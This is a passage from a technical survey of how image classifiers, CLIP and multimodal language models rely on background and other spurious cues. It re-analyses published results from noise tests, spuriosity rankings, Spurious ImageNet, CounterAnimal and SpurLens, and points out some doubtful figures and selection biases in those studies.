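| ResNeXt-50 | 88.07% | 91.19% |
| ResNet-34 | 84.69% | 85.12% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 93.09% | 93.36% |

Noise can improve accuracy in particular classes. In Singla and Feizi's tests, noise on a core feature of the class projectile raised the ResNet-50's accuracy by 9.2 points, perhaps because it made the photographs look less like those of missile, a very similar class. Noise on the context could also hide misleading cues. Still, an average gain of 4 points over 985 classes is hard to believe, especially when most of the other convolutional networks lost accuracy.

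The clean accuracy figures may be unreliable. EfficientNet-B4 is a larger version of EfficientNet-B0, yet its clean accuracy in the table is lower (87.18% compared with 89.52%). The clean and noise columns may cover different photographs. The noise tests use only photographs with a core mask, while Singla and colleagues describe the table as covering the whole test set, which also includes photographs chosen only for their spurious features. If the clean column includes these and they are harder to classify, clean accuracy is too low for every model, and the true losses from noise are larger than the published ones. But this wouldn't explain why EfficientNet-B4 scores lower than EfficientNet-B0, so there may be a separate problem with how images were fed to EfficientNet-B4.

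RCS doesn't use clean accuracy, so a mistake confined to that column wouldn't affect it. Such a mistake might weaken the paper's argument that clean accuracy is an insufficient measure of a model, though. Singla and colleagues support that argument by pointing out that EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 differ by only 0.37 points in clean accuracy but by 9.23 points in core accuracy. If EfficientNet-B4's true clean accuracy is several points higher, the two networks don't have similar clean accuracy.

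## What noise tests say about supervised, self-supervised and image-text models

Two studies from 2022 used noise tests to compare families of models. Moayeri and colleagues tested 17 models on RIVAL10, using hand-drawn outlines and seven noise levels. Singla and colleagues tested 42 models on Salient ImageNet-1M, using core masks and one noise level. They say their results support the earlier ones, especially the low scores of transformers and adversarially trained ResNets. The support is weaker than it looks because some differences shrink or reverse when we compare the published accuracies in another way.

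### RIVAL10

RIVAL10 has 26,484 photographs in ten classes, with 5,308 set aside for testing. Each class combines two ImageNet classes. The dog class, for example, contains Labradors and golden retrievers, and the deer class contains gazelles and impalas, which are antelopes. Crowd workers outlined the objects and marked 18 attributes, such as wings, wheels and floppy ears.

Moayeri and colleagues froze each network, including CLIP, and trained a linear probe on the same labelled photographs to choose among the ten classes, which makes the comparison fairly even. The probes' clean accuracy ranged from 91.8% to 99.7%.

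The robust ResNets had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity (RFS), far below that of standard ResNets. SimCLR, a self-supervised ResNet-50, had the next lowest. Contrastive training was generally associated with a lower RFS in both ResNets and transformers, although CLIP was the only contrastive method tested on transformers. DeiT had a much lower RFS than ViT. The RFS of transformers rises with the noise level, and was sometimes lower than that of ResNets when the noise was weak.

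Errors on clean photographs could explain part of this, since they usually pull both RFS and relative core sensitivity (RCS) towards zero. The robust ResNet-50 misclassified about 6% of the clean test photographs, compared with 0.9% for the standard one. But a second robust ResNet-50, trained with a smaller budget for tampering, misclassified only 2.7%, and Moayeri and colleagues found that the size of the budget made little difference to RFS. Clean errors can't explain the gap between DeiT and ViT, because both families were about equally accurate.

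Sensitivity to noise also depended heavily on the class. For ships and birds, many networks were more sensitive to noise in the background than on the object. Saliency maps highlighted water and coasts behind the ships, and twigs and branches behind the birds. ViTs were an exception, with high foreground sensitivity in every class examined.

Moayeri and colleagues also turned the whole background grey. Robust ResNets and SimCLR lost the most accuracy, which fits their low RFS, while transformers did well. When they trained new probes on the photographs with grey backgrounds, accuracy stayed high only with the transformers' features. This shows that transformers' features describe the object well without its context, though transformers may simply cope better with large blank regions.

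Greying out a single attribute, such as a wheel or an ear, usually lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The largest average drop was about 3.5 points, for CLIP ResNets. Like people, the networks could usually recognise an object without one of its parts.

RIVAL10 has only ten very different classes, so it can't show how much models rely on context in harder tasks. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that models might rely on context less when making finer distinctions, or more because they need all the available information.

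### Forty-two ImageNet models

Singla and colleagues used the full task of 1,000 classes. They left the supervised networks unchanged and added linear probes to the self-supervised ones. They tested CLIP as a zero-shot classifier, averaging the encodings of eight captions for each class. Here are eight of the 42 models:

| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
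|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | 92.2% | 84.5% | 57.6% | 0.46 |
| Robust ResNet-50, budget 3 | Adversarial | 82.0% | 76.9% | 56.3% | 0.31 |
| SimCLR ResNet-50 | Self-supervised | 87.1% | 75.1% | 53.5% | 0.30 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Image-text, zero-shot | 68.7% | 55.9% | 31.2% | 0.28 |
| DINO ViT-S/16 | Self-supervised | 91.2% | 85.3% | 70.0% | 0.34 |
| ViT-B/16 | Supervised | 88.7% | 83.5% | 71.5% | 0.27 |
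| DeiT-B/16 | Supervised, heavily altered images | 95.8% | 94.6% | 91.6% | 0.22 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Image-text, zero-shot | 76.6% | 69.3% | 58.9% | 0.14 |

(The letters S and B stand for the small and base sizes of a transformer, T for tiny, and the final number is the width of its patches in pixels.)

Mean RCS was 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers. Within CLIP, the ResNets also averaged higher than the transformers, at 0.25 compared with 0.13. Model size had small and inconsistent effects.

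Self-supervision lowered RCS by 0.15 in ResNets and raised it by about 0.10 in transformers. The increase depends heavily on the baseline, which seems to be the average of all the supervised transformers. Most of these are DeiT, ConViT and Swin models, which score low. Among small transformers with 16-pixel patches, DINO and MoCo-v3 both scored 0.34, well above DeiT (0.20) but only slightly above an ordinary ViT (0.31).

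The studies appear to conflict because they tested different training methods. Moayeri and colleagues found that contrastive training lowered the scores of transformers when they compared CLIP with supervised models. The transformers that improved in the larger study were trained with DINO and MoCo-v3, which use no text.

### Ranking the models without their clean errors

Clean errors dilute RCS much more for some models than for others. By my calculation from the published figures, they account for 27% of the RCS denominator for ResNet-50, 62% for DeiT-B/16 and 65% for CLIP ViT-B/16.

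To remove this effect, we can divide the gap between core and spurious accuracy by the sum of the two losses, a ratio I will call the loss contrast. It is 1 if only core noise lowers accuracy and 0 if both kinds lower it equally. The losses below come from Singla and colleagues, but the loss contrasts are my own arithmetic:

| Model | Lost to context noise | Lost to core noise | RCS | Loss contrast |
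|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50, budget 3 | 5.1 | 25.7 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.8 | 34.6 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| DINO ViT-S/16 | 5.8 | 21.2 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| ViT-B/16 | 5.2 | 17.2 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 12.9 | 37.5 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| SimCLR ResNet-50 | 12.1 | 33.7 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 7.3 | 17.7 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| ViT-T/16 | 24.3 | 49.3 | 0.52 | 0.34 |

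The ranking of ResNet-50, DeiT-B/16 and CLIP ViT-B/16 depends on the measure. DeiT loses by far the least accuracy to context noise, and ResNet-50 loses slightly more than CLIP. By RCS, ResNet-50 is clearly best and CLIP worst. By loss contrast, CLIP is still last, but DeiT comes close to ResNet-50.

The tiny ViT changes rank the most. It has the fourth-highest RCS of all 42 models but comes last by loss contrast. Its RCS is high even though context noise lowers its accuracy by 24 points, because its mean accuracy under noise is 24%, and below 50% a lower accuracy raises RCS.

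Loss contrast has problems too, because it depends on the doubtful clean accuracy figures. The four convolutional networks that appear to gain accuracy from context noise get impossible values, including about 10 for EfficientNet-B4. For models with small losses, loss contrast is also very sensitive to errors in clean accuracy. DeiT-B/16's place in the ranking is uncertain because its loss contrast would fall from 0.57 to 0.41, close to CLIP's, if every clean figure were one point too low. ResNet-50's would fall only from 0.63 to 0.61.

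Leaving out the four networks with impossible values makes the difference between the two architectures smaller but doesn't eliminate it. The average loss contrast is then 0.66 for convolutional networks and 0.54 for transformers.

### Adversarial training

Moayeri and colleagues were surprised that robust ResNets had such low RFS, since earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds to vulnerability to adversarial attacks. Singla and colleagues report a similar result, with a mean RCS of 0.44 for standard ResNets and 0.38 for robust ones.

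The individual scores support this only for the larger budget:

| Network | Standard | Robust, budget 1 | Robust, budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.31 |

With a budget of 1, the robust networks score at least as high as the standard ones. On RIVAL10, by contrast, the size of the budget hardly mattered. The networks with a budget of 3 also make many more errors on clean images. When we exclude these errors, loss contrast falls from 0.69 to 0.61 for ResNet-18 but rises from 0.63 to 0.67 for ResNet-50.

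The evidence that adversarial training increases reliance on context therefore comes mostly from RIVAL10, where the grey-background and noise tests agree, and the larger study adds little. Whether adversarial training has this effect matters for Salient ImageNet because its features come from a robust ResNet-50. If it does, the top five features of each class may include more spurious ones than a standard network's would.

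### Why transformers might score lower

Singla and colleagues suggest that transformers rely more on context because they lack suitable built-in assumptions about images. Attention can combine information from a duck and a distant part of the pond in a single layer, while a convolutional network needs many layers.

Training must matter as well, because transformers score lower mainly among supervised and CLIP models. With DINO, the small transformer with 16-pixel patches and the ResNet-50 both scored 0.34. With MoCo-v3, the transformers scored 0.34 and 0.29 and the ResNet-50 scored 0.28.

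One possible explanation is that DeiT, ConViT and Swin mostly follow the same training procedure, which heavily alters the training images. Singla and colleagues suspect that many of these alterations damage the core region. For example, a random crop of a photograph labelled "drake" can leave mostly water.

The low RFS of DeiT on RIVAL10 fits this idea, but ViT had also trained on a larger set of photographs. In the 42-model study, DeiT-B/16 has a lower RCS than ViT-B/16 (0.22 vs. 0.27) but a slightly higher loss contrast (0.57 vs. 0.54). Self-supervised methods also alter their training images heavily, but they did not lower the scores of transformers. Singla and colleagues call for more detailed experiments. A direct test would be to train the same transformer on the same photographs with and without the alterations.

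The evidence on patch size is more consistent. Increasing patch width from 16 to 32 pixels lowered the average RCS of the small and base ViTs from 0.29 to 0.19, and that of CLIP's transformers from 0.14 to 0.12. Loss contrast fell too, from about 0.53 to 0.43 for the ViTs. Moayeri and colleagues found the same trend on RIVAL10. Perhaps larger patches more often contain parts of both the object and its surroundings, which makes the two harder to separate. But smaller patches didn't help DINO, which scored 0.33 with 8-pixel patches and 0.34 with 16-pixel ones.

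The larger study used only one noise level, which may also have put transformers at a disadvantage. That level is close to the second-lowest of the seven used on RIVAL10, in the range where Moayeri and colleagues sometimes found that transformers scored lower than ResNets.

Moayeri and colleagues interpret the rise in transformers' RFS as a sign that these models can shift attention away from corrupted regions. A simpler possibility is that weak noise causes few extra errors in a transformer, so its clean errors make up much of the denominator and keep the score low. As the noise gets stronger, the extra errors outnumber the clean ones, and the score can rise even if the network's use of the two regions hasn't changed. ResNets make many extra errors even under weak noise, so their scores would change less. Publishing the accuracy losses at each noise level would help distinguish these explanations.

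### Whether CLIP relies most on context

CLIP's transformers have the two lowest RCS values of the 42 models. Singla and colleagues conjecture that the text used in zero-shot classification makes CLIP more vulnerable to spurious features. This can't be the only reason for its low scores, because Moayeri and colleagues replaced the text with a probe and still found lower RFS. The image encoder may itself represent context strongly. Captions often mention surroundings, so training an encoder to match them can teach it to represent, for example, a pond as well as the duck on it.

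But zero-shot classification affects the size of the difference. CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassifies 23% of the photographs before noise is added, compared with 4% for DeiT-B/16. If CLIP started from DeiT's clean accuracy and lost as many points to noise as it does now, its RCS would be 0.31, higher than DeiT's, instead of 0.14.

The supervised models had also trained on the test photographs, which gave them an advantage. Even so, context noise lowered the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50 about as much as that of CLIP ViT-B/16.

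Tests on single features avoid the RCS denominator altogether. Singla and colleagues show 23 background features that workers had labelled as spurious, along with the accuracy that four models lost when noise was added to each one. One caption is mislabelled. For the other 22, my averages are:

| Model | Average loss from noise on one background feature |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 44 points |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 43 points |
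| EfficientNet-B7 | 19 points |
| ViT-B/32 | 16 points |

CLIP ViT-B/32 and the supervised ViT-B/32 have the same patch size and nearly the same architecture, but CLIP lost more accuracy in 21 of the 22 cases. For three-toed sloths, noise on one background feature lowered CLIP's accuracy from 67.7% to zero, while the supervised ViT lost 4.6 percentage points.

This is better evidence against CLIP than its RCS, but the researchers chose the examples to illustrate spurious features, so the averages don't describe ImageNet as a whole. CLIP also loses more accuracy than the supervised ViT when noise covers the core region, so some of the difference comes from CLIP being more sensitive to noise in general.

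The supervised ViT lost less accuracy than ResNet-50 in all 22 of these cases, although its RCS is lower (0.18 against 0.46). A model can have a low RCS even if it loses little accuracy when the context is damaged, because damaging the object doesn't reduce its accuracy much either. The ViT might therefore be a reasonable choice for noisy surroundings, but its small loss is weaker evidence of whether it uses the object.

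### Removing patches instead of adding noise

Transformers can still run when some patches of an image are missing, so they can be tested without adding unfamiliar pixels. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) used this to compare training methods in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*. They were mainly from Ghent University, with one researcher at the University of Liège.

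They divided each photograph into 196 patches, removed one patch at a time and measured how much the network's confidence in the correct class fell. They then used two ratios to compare patches outside the object's bounding box with patches inside it. One divides the average fall for outside patches by the average fall for inside patches. The other does the same with the largest falls. A ratio above 1 means the outside patches mattered more.

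The three networks were all ViT-B/16 models. One had supervised training, one used DINO, and the third was a masked autoencoder (MAE), a self-supervised model that learns by reconstructing missing parts of images. The researchers used ImageNet's validation photographs, so the networks had not trained on them. They left out photographs in which the box covered almost the whole image. These are the ratios for the 26,317 remaining photographs that all three networks classified correctly:

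| Training | Ratio of averages | Ratio of largest falls |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| DINO | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| MAE | 0.61 | 0.68 |

All three networks relied more on patches inside the box, and DINO did so most strongly. Since the architecture is the same, the difference must come from training. The results also suggest that self-supervision has no single effect on transformers, because the preference for patches inside the box was stronger in DINO than in the supervised network, but weaker in MAE. On photographs that at least one network misclassified, DINO's lead was much smaller.

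The results for individual classes agree with those from Hard ImageNet. Space bar and puck were among the three classes with the highest ratio of largest falls for every network, and balance beam, volleyball and miniskirt were also near the top of some lists. For the supervised network, the most influential patch outside a space bar mattered about five times as much as the most influential patch inside it. Kang and colleagues examined several hundred photographs with high ratios and found that some of the ratios were high because of poor bounding boxes. Other photographs had very small objects, prominent people or watermarks.

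The effect of object size is harder to interpret. In the supervised network, the ratio of largest falls was 0.88 for the smallest objects and 0.51 for the largest, while the ratio of averages rose from 0.37 to 0.64. The ratio of largest falls may be higher for small objects partly because they leave more patches outside the box, and the largest value among many patches tends to be higher than the largest among a few.

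Removing one patch at a time probably understates reliance on widespread context. If water fills 80 patches, removing one leaves 79, and the network can still recognise the water. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure captures each patch's separate effect but not effects that depend on several patches together. Adding noise to the whole background detects this reliance better.

They also compared the two tests on 4,375 photographs from 20 Salient ImageNet classes, using noise with $\sigma = 0.25$. For each photograph, they checked whether both tests gave the same result for which was more important, the object or the context. With the ratio of averages, the tests agreed on 59.5% of photographs for the supervised network, 65.8% for MAE and 79.5% for DINO.

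Kang and colleagues call this broadly consistent, but chance alone could produce much of the agreement. For example, if each test independently favoured the object in 80% of photographs, the two tests would agree on 68%. Results for single photographs therefore depend heavily on the test, and an average over thousands of photographs is more reliable.

### Newer encoders

All the models in these comparisons date from 2022 or earlier. *RADIO1D* (2026) names DINOv3 and SigLIP2 as popular encoders and notes that many models that process both images and text use SigLIP2. The rankings of DINO and CLIP may not apply to these newer encoders, because both the training data and methods have changed. The SigLIP2 results on Hard ImageNet cover only 15 classes and don't show where it falls in the RCS ranking.

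Newer encoders may also need different tests. *RADIO1D* visualises SigLIP2's features and finds three patches, in the same positions in every image, that seem to hold information about the whole picture. If one of these positions lies outside the object, adding noise there or removing the patch could lower accuracy whatever that part of the photograph shows. The test would then count the loss as reliance on context.

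## Tests on unaltered photographs

Noise tests use images that no camera would produce, and their results can change with the strength of the noise. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, add that some models, especially vision transformers, are also trained on noisy images, so they may lose little accuracy under noise whichever part of the image they rely on.

Unaltered photographs avoid the problems of adding noise but give researchers less control. Researchers can add noise to one region without changing the rest of the picture, whereas two photographs of otters differ in many ways besides the amount of water. Researchers must also choose which photographs to compare, and their choice can favour some models over others.

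### Ranking photographs by spuriosity

Some photographs of a class contain more of its spurious features than others do. Spuriosity measures how strongly those features are present in an image. Moayeri and colleagues calculate it from the robust ResNet-50 and the labels in Salient ImageNet-1M. Let $S(c)$ be the set of features that workers labelled as spurious for class $c$, and let $r_i(x)$ be the value of feature $i$ in photograph $x$. The spuriosity of the photograph is

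$$\frac{1}{|S(c)|}\sum_{i \in S(c)} \frac{r_i(x)-\mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

where $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are the mean and standard deviation of feature $i$ over the photographs of the class.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the class otter has two spurious features, water and reeds. Water has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and reeds have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. In one photograph, the water feature has a value of 2.0, which is 2 standard deviations above its mean, and the reeds feature has a value of 0.1, which is 1 standard deviation below its mean. The photograph's spuriosity is the average of 2 and −1, or 0.5. Without division by the standard deviation, the water feature would dominate the ranking because its values are larger.

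In the real ranking for otter, the photographs at the top show a lot of water and those at the bottom show otters on land. The spurious gap is a model's accuracy on the top photographs minus its accuracy on the bottom ones. Moayeri and colleagues used the 10 highest-ranked and 10 lowest-ranked of the 50 validation photographs in each of the 357 classes with a labelled spurious feature. ImageNet models have not trained on these photographs, which removes one of the problems with the Salient ImageNet noise tests.

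All 89 models tested were less accurate on the low-spuriosity photographs, by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points. The models do worse when the usual context is missing, but the missing context may not be the cause. An otter on land, for example, may also be in an unusual pose or further from the camera.

The ranking can reveal cues that are hard to see in a heatmap. Moayeri and colleagues trained a new final layer on the robust ResNet-50's frozen features to tell blond from brown hair in photographs of celebrities. The heatmap for one important brown-hair feature showed only that it responded to faces. But the people at the two ends of the ranking appeared to differ in race, which suggested that the classifier might be using skin colour. Singla and Feizi had warned that their heatmaps could miss such cues.

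### CLIP and adversarially trained models

Accurate models tend to do better on both high- and low-spuriosity photographs, so comparing them by the raw gap isn't fair. Moayeri and colleagues therefore fitted a straight line that predicts a model's accuracy on low-spuriosity photographs from its accuracy on high-spuriosity ones. A model's *effective robustness* is how far its actual low-spuriosity accuracy lies above this line. For example, if the line predicts 70% and the model reaches 75%, its effective robustness is 5 points.

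They disagree with themselves about the result. In their introduction they write that CLIP models are the most biased and adversarially trained models the least. Their results section and appendix report the reverse: zero-shot CLIP has the highest effective robustness and adversarially trained ResNets have the lowest. A footnote also calls the CLIP models the most exceptional in their robustness. Both passages cite the same two earlier papers in support, so the introduction most likely swaps the two families by mistake. Differences between the other training methods were small. (The paper shows the values for each method only in charts.)

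The result for adversarial training agrees with the noise tests on RIVAL10, in which robust ResNets were unusually sensitive to the context. However, the ranking may be biased against these models. It uses neurons that add to the class scores of a robust ResNet-50, so these neurons necessarily add less to that network's scores on low-spuriosity photographs. Other robust ResNets probably have similar neurons and would be affected in the same way.

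The result for CLIP conflicts with the noise tests, where its transformers had the lowest RCS. One likely reason is that the two methods test different cues. Noise damages everything outside the core region, including any cue that CLIP learned from its own training images. The ranking covers only cues that an ImageNet model uses, and CLIP may have been less likely to learn them.

Fitting a linear probe to CLIP on ImageNet considerably reduces the model's effective robustness, which also supports this explanation. The encoder doesn't change, so the probe must have learned to give more weight to ImageNet's spurious features. The CLIP models tested on RIVAL10 also had probes, which may partly explain their low scores.

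### Classes where the spurious feature lowers accuracy

The average gap was negative in 15.7% of the 357 classes (about 56), meaning that models did worse when the spurious feature was strongly present. The most striking case is car wheel, whose spurious feature is the metal body of a car. For this class, models were on average 54.2 percentage points less accurate on high-spuriosity photographs than on low-spuriosity ones.

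Moayeri and colleagues explain this as a *spurious feature collision*. A car body is evidence for "car wheel", but it is stronger evidence for one of ImageNet's car classes. Such overlaps are common, since 63.8% of the labelled spurious features are core for some other class. Neuhaus and colleagues describe similar shared spurious features, such as water jets.

Many of these errors are arguably faults in the labels. A photograph labelled "car wheel" that shows a whole car contains both objects, but ImageNet accepts only one answer. Other classes with strongly negative gaps contain photographs where a computer monitor or a spider is more prominent than the labelled object.

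Negative gaps also make a model's average gap harder to interpret. A model that relies heavily on context may have a gap of +40 points in one class and −40 in another, which average to zero. A small average gap is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores context.

### Photographs of the spurious feature alone

The ranking shows what happens when an object appears without its usual context. Neuhaus and colleagues tested the opposite case with photographs that show the spurious feature but not the object, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird. Their dataset, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 such photographs for each of 100 classes. Salient ImageNet reports no spurious feature for 46 of these classes, so the ranking can't cover them.

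The photographs come from OpenImages, a public collection of about 9 million images. For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues sorted the images by how strongly they activated the spurious component found with neural PCA. They kept an image only if at least two of four ImageNet classifiers wrongly assigned it to the class and two people agreed that it showed the spurious feature without the object.

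They score a model by comparing these photographs with ImageNet's validation photographs of the class. Let $p_c$ be the probability that the model gives to class $c$. The score for the class is the area under the curve (AUC), which equals

$$\mathrm{AUC}_c = P\big(p_c(x) > p_c(z)\big)$$

for a randomly chosen genuine photograph $x$ and a randomly chosen photograph $z$ of the spurious feature alone, with ties counting as half. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that can't tell the two groups apart scores 0.5.

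The robust ResNet-50 that Neuhaus and colleagues trained their method on scored 0.246 for band aid. In about three out of four comparisons, it rated the picture without a band aid as more likely to show one. It did almost as badly on flagpole (0.279), where the spurious feature is a US flag, and on bookshop (0.332), where it is a storefront.

A classifier can have a high AUC and still make many mistakes, because AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.93 for quill, whose spurious feature is handwritten text, yet it labelled more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting "quill". It was slightly more confident when a quill was present, which was enough for a high score. For puck, its AUC was 0.69, although it labelled every photograph without a puck as "puck". Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the classifier never learned what a puck looks like.

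### Models pretrained on more data

The usual ImageNet training set has 1,000 classes and is also called ImageNet-1k. The larger ImageNet-21k includes separate classes for some of the spurious features, such as flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus. Training on it pushes a network to distinguish a feeder from a hummingbird, because each has its own label.

Neuhaus and colleagues report the average AUC over the 100 classes for many networks. In this selection, the middle column gives networks that trained on ImageNet-21k and then received further training, or fine-tuning, on ImageNet-1k:

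| Network | ImageNet-1k only | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | ImageNet-21k only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.802 | 0.892 | 0.939 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 0.846 | 0.892 | 0.919 |
| DeiT3-L | 0.863 | 0.895 | not tested |
| DeiT3-S | 0.851 | 0.845 | not tested |

Pretraining helped nine of the ten networks that Neuhaus and colleagues tested both with and without it, and the median increase was about 0.06. Fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k usually removed part of the benefit. In their figures, Swin-B's score rose from 0.808 before fine-tuning to 0.877 after, although they say that Swin transformers also lost part of the benefit.

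Pretraining on captions also helped, but no more than pretraining on ImageNet-21k. A large CLIP transformer further trained on ImageNet-1k scored 0.912, while a similar transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k scored 0.914. No architecture had a clear advantage. Among ordinary networks trained only on ImageNet-1k, scores ranged from 0.748 for a ResNet-101 to 0.882 for VOLO-D5, a transformer. The two robust ResNet-50s scored only 0.630 and 0.651.

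Each photograph was included only if at least two of four particular classifiers misclassified it, so the comparisons favor models that make different mistakes from those four. The four included a ConvNeXt-B and the robust ResNet-50 that scored lowest in the comparison. The two ConvNeXts in the table seem to benefit most from pretraining, perhaps because the photographs were unusually hard for the versions trained only on ImageNet-1k.

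Without using automatic selection, Neuhaus and colleagues collected ten photographs each of bird feeders, US flags, and the canals and buildings that accompany gondolas. The robust ResNet-50 still predicted hummingbird for six of the feeders, flagpole for seven of the flags and gondola for eight of the canal scenes. So automatic selection did not create the problem, at least for this network, but 30 photographs are too few to compare models.

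A later study, *From What to How* (2025), tested CLIP on 50 of these spurious features and on cues that had triggered confident mistakes in CLIP itself, which makes the test less one-sided. CLIP was more robust to spurious features than linear classifiers, and larger CLIP models did better. CLIP did much worse with ambiguous names, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine, and with images that contained misleading text.

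### The same animals in different surroundings

CLIP does well on tests of spurious cues taken from ImageNet models, but it may have learned different ones. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a dataset called CounterAnimal to look for the spurious cues that CLIP itself learned. They took photographs of animals from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings, and removed those in which the animal was mostly hidden or filled only a small part of the picture. They then labelled each background by hand as water, snow, grass, sky and so on.

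Next they ran one CLIP model on the photographs as a zero-shot classifier. It was a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million images with captions. They kept an animal only if the model's accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each one, the background with the highest accuracy became the easy group and the one with the lowest became the hard group. The final set has 45 animal classes, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. These are some of the results for the model that chose the groups:

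| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice bear | Snow | 97.6% | Grass | 70.9% |
| Black swan | Water | 93.6% | Earth | 68.9% |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.8% | Tree | 41.8% |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.9% | Hand | 17.0% |

Wang and colleagues then tested other models on the same photographs. All 21 CLIP models they tested were less accurate on the hard group, by 9 to 30 points. ImageNet models were more robust than CLIP models to these background changes. An earlier presentation of the project, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, concluded that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP, without limiting the claim to this dataset.

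That broader conclusion doesn't follow, because Wang and colleagues used a CLIP model to choose the backgrounds, so the test contains only changes that lower CLIP's accuracy. A background that lowered an ImageNet model's accuracy but not CLIP's would never have become a hard group. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this bias and say the dataset is meant to find CLIP's spurious features. They also point out that earlier tests had the opposite bias, because researchers designed them around the failures of ImageNet models.

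The model used to choose the groups lost 30.2 points, more than any other. Models with the same architecture but other training data lost 22 to 24 points, and other transformers trained on the same data lost 18 to 21. Some of the first model's loss was therefore specific to it, which is an effect of the selection. But the other models also lost a lot, so many of the backgrounds that were difficult for the first model are difficult for CLIP models in general.

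To treat CLIP and ImageNet models equally, researchers would select half of a dataset's backgrounds using one CLIP model and the other half using one ImageNet model, then test other models on all of them. Without such a test, the results from CounterAnimal and the spuriosity ranking are compatible, because each family is more robust to the cues that researchers found with the other.

### Background or pose

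The animals in the two groups differ in more than their backgrounds. A vulture against the sky is probably flying, while a vulture in a tree is sitting with its wings folded, and a model may recognise one pose more easily than the other. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) argues that much of the lost accuracy on CounterAnimal comes from changes in viewpoint and scale and from confusion between similar species.

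*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested this more directly with OCCAM, a method that masks the background before classifying the object. If a model's errors came from the background, masking should close the gap between the groups. For two strong CLIP models, the gaps stayed at about 10 and 6 percentage points with or without OCCAM. The study concludes that reliance on background can't fully explain these models' original gaps. Masked images are unfamiliar to the models, so an unchanged gap doesn't prove that background has no effect, but it is a reason to treat CounterAnimal's losses as an upper estimate of that effect.

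Wang and colleagues also report that larger CLIP models are more robust, and so are those trained on carefully filtered data, while adding more data of the same quality doesn't reliably help. The losses in percentage points support this, but the picture changes if we divide the error rate on hard photographs by the error rate on easy ones:

| CLIP model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Loss in points | Ratio of error rates |
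|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 | 1.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B (filtered) | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 | 2.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B (filtered) | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |

All 21 models make between 1.5 and 2.1 times as many errors on the hard photographs as on the others. The larger models make fewer errors in both groups, but their ratios are no lower, so it isn't clear that they depend less on the background.

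### Models that answer questions about images

Multimodal language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text, can say that an object is absent. This allows *SpurLens* to separate two kinds of failure. A model may miss an object that appears without its usual context, or it may hallucinate an object when only the context is there. Each failure has its own gap:

$$\text{recognition gap} = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{object, cue}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{object, no cue})$$

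$$\text{hallucination gap} = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{no object, cue}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{no object, no cue})$$

The model Llama-3.2, for example, recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but only 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. This drop corresponds to the spurious gap. When there was no hydrant, the model was seven times as likely to report one in a street scene as in a random image. This second comparison resembles the test in Spurious ImageNet.

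GPT-4 proposes cues for an object, then answers questions that filter out unsuitable ones, such as parts of the object. An object detector, which finds named things in images, ranks the photographs by how confidently it detects each cue. The researchers ask the model being tested, using three different wordings, whether the object is present in the photographs at either end of each ranking. They keep the cue with the largest gap in results between the two ends. In a check on 45 classes, people agreed with the detector about 90% of the time on whether a cue was present.

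The 2026 version of the paper covers five models. The ImageNet rows use the same 100 classes as Spurious ImageNet, and COCO is a collection of everyday scenes:

| Model | Photographs | Object found, with cue | Object found, no cue | Hallucinated, with cue | Hallucinated, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | ImageNet | 98.4% | 91.7% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | ImageNet | 97.0% | 83.3% | 18.8% | 1.9% |
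| Llama-3.2 | ImageNet | 90.6% | 72.9% | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | ImageNet | 93.0% | 77.3% | 18.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | ImageNet | 95.7% | 83.8% | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2-VL | COCO | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | COCO | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
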